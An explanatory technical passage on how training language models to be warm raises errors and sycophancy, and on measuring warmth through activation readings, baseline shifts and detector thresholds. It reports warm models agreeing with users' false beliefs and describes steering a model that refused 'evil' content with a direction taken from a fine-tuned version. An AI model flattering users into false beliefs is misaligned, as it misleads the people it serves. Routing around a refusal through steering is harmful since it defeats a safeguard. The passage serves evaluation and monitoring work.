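The best evidence on what happens when developers increase warmth comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They defined a model's warmth as the extent to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on the rewritten replies. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The new models' replies were warmer according to both human raters and an automatic measure of wording.

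The researchers compared each model with its original on factual questions, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages across models and tasks were near or below the bottom of that range:

| What the user's message contained | Average increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
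| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35% across the tasks, so an increase of 7.4 points is substantial. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), published under the same title, gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it can't, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

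Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold versions of the same replies left their error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they validated the user, so warmth in the narrow sense may not be the whole cause.

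The researchers measured behaviour but not activations. A warmth reading could show whether the change in tone appears in the model's activations, and perhaps whether it appears before the reply begins, but not whether the answers are still accurate. "I'm so sorry you're feeling low, and you're right, the Earth is flat" and "I'm so sorry you're feeling low, but the Earth is round" could get the same warmth score. Ogasawara and colleagues had very warm answers that contradicted the user, which shows that warmth doesn't require agreement.

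Checking accuracy requires questions with known answers, but even these may not reveal a loss of accuracy. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the original models. A developer should include messages from sad users and users with false beliefs, because errors increased most in those cases.

### Comparing a model before and after retraining

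A reading can rise after retraining even if the replies are no warmer. Training changes the weights, which can add a constant to every activation's score. To detect this, a developer can have both models read the same texts. Suppose the average scores along the original direction are:

| Model taking the reading | Original model's replies | Retrained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 5.5 |
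| Retrained | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The warmth score rises by 2.7 after retraining when each model processes its own replies. But when the same model processes both sets of replies, the retrained model's score only 1.5 higher than the original's. The other 1.2 appears even when the two models process identical text. If recipes and computer code also score 1.2 higher in the retrained model, the baseline has shifted, and the developer should subtract the difference. If only conversations score higher, retraining may have changed how the model represents warmth in them.

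Retraining can also change the gap between warm and cold texts. A fixed set of warm and cold reference texts can correct for both changes:

*relative warmth = (score − cold average) / (warm average − cold average)*

If the references average 2 and 6 in the original model and its own replies average 4, the replies have a relative warmth of (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If retraining moves the references to 3.2 and 7.2 and the new model's replies average 6.7, their relative warmth is (6.7 − 3.2)/4 = 0.88. Subtracting the new lower reference removes the shift of 1.2, so the increase of 0.38 is the 1.5 that came from the replies, divided by the gap of 4 between the references.

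Retraining may change the direction, so the developer should estimate it again and test the old and new directions on held-out texts. Both estimates should use the same contrastive texts. If each model writes its own, a model trained to be warm may write "cold" texts that are less hostile, which would change the estimated direction even if the model represents warmth in the same way as before.

One experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that a direction can still work after fine-tuning. The original gpt-oss-20b would not write examples of an "evil" character, so they calculated the direction in a fine-tuned version that would. Adding it to the original model produced replies with an average "evil" score of up to 62 out of 100. However, this experiment tested steering, and a direction can still steer a related model when baseline readings have shifted too far for an old detection threshold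 to work.

### Thresholds and rare cold replies

If a model is warm by default, cold replies may be rare, and most of the replies that a detector flags as cold can then be false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of cold replies (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of other replies unflagged (its *specificity*). If 1% of replies are cold, about 84% of the flagged replies are false alarms.

Of 10,000 replies, 100 are cold, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. That makes 590 flagged replies, so the share that are cold is

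*95 / (95 + 495) = 16%*

On a test set with equal numbers of cold and other replies, 95% of the replies the detector flags would be cold. If retraining makes the model warmer and 0.1% of its replies are cold, only about 2% of the replies it flags would be cold, even though the detector hasn't changed.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cold replies. Suppose the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spreads. Sensitivity and specificity of 95% then correspond to an effect size of 3.3, and moving the threshold gives these results for the same 10,000 replies:

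| Specificity | Cold replies flagged (of 100) | False alarms | Share of flagged replies that are cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.5% | 76 | 50 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 58 | 10 | 85% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a person reviews every flagged reply and a missed cold reply could harm someone in distress, 495 false alarms may be acceptable. If the system automatically rewrites flagged replies, a stricter threshold makes more sense. These figures are probably optimistic for everyday conversation. If the gap between the warm and cold averages is half as large there as in prepared texts, a threshold midway between them gives a sensitivity and specificity of 79%, and only about 4% of flagged replies are cold.

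False alarms also add up over a conversation. With a specificity of 95% and independent errors, a conversation of ten friendly replies has a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be lower. The false alarms would then be concentrated among certain users or topics.

Counting flagged replies is a poor way to measure the effect of retraining. If the share of cold replies falls from 1% to 0.1%, the detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity flags 5.1% of replies instead of 5.9%. But if the share stays at 1% and a shifted baseline raises the specificity to 96%, the flagged share falls further, to 4.9%, which the developer would mistake for an improvement. Comparing average relative warmth doesn't require a threshold, but it can miss a change that affects only a few replies.

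Checking a threshold for rare cases takes a lot of labelled text. By the Wilson interval, showing that the specificity is at least 99.9% would take about 3,800 warm replies with no false alarms. Missed cold replies are even harder to find. In the first example, the detector leaves 9,410 replies unflagged, and only five of them are cold. A person who read 200 of these at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Reading more of the unflagged replies that score just above the threshold for coldness is more efficient, because the missed ones are more likely to be there.
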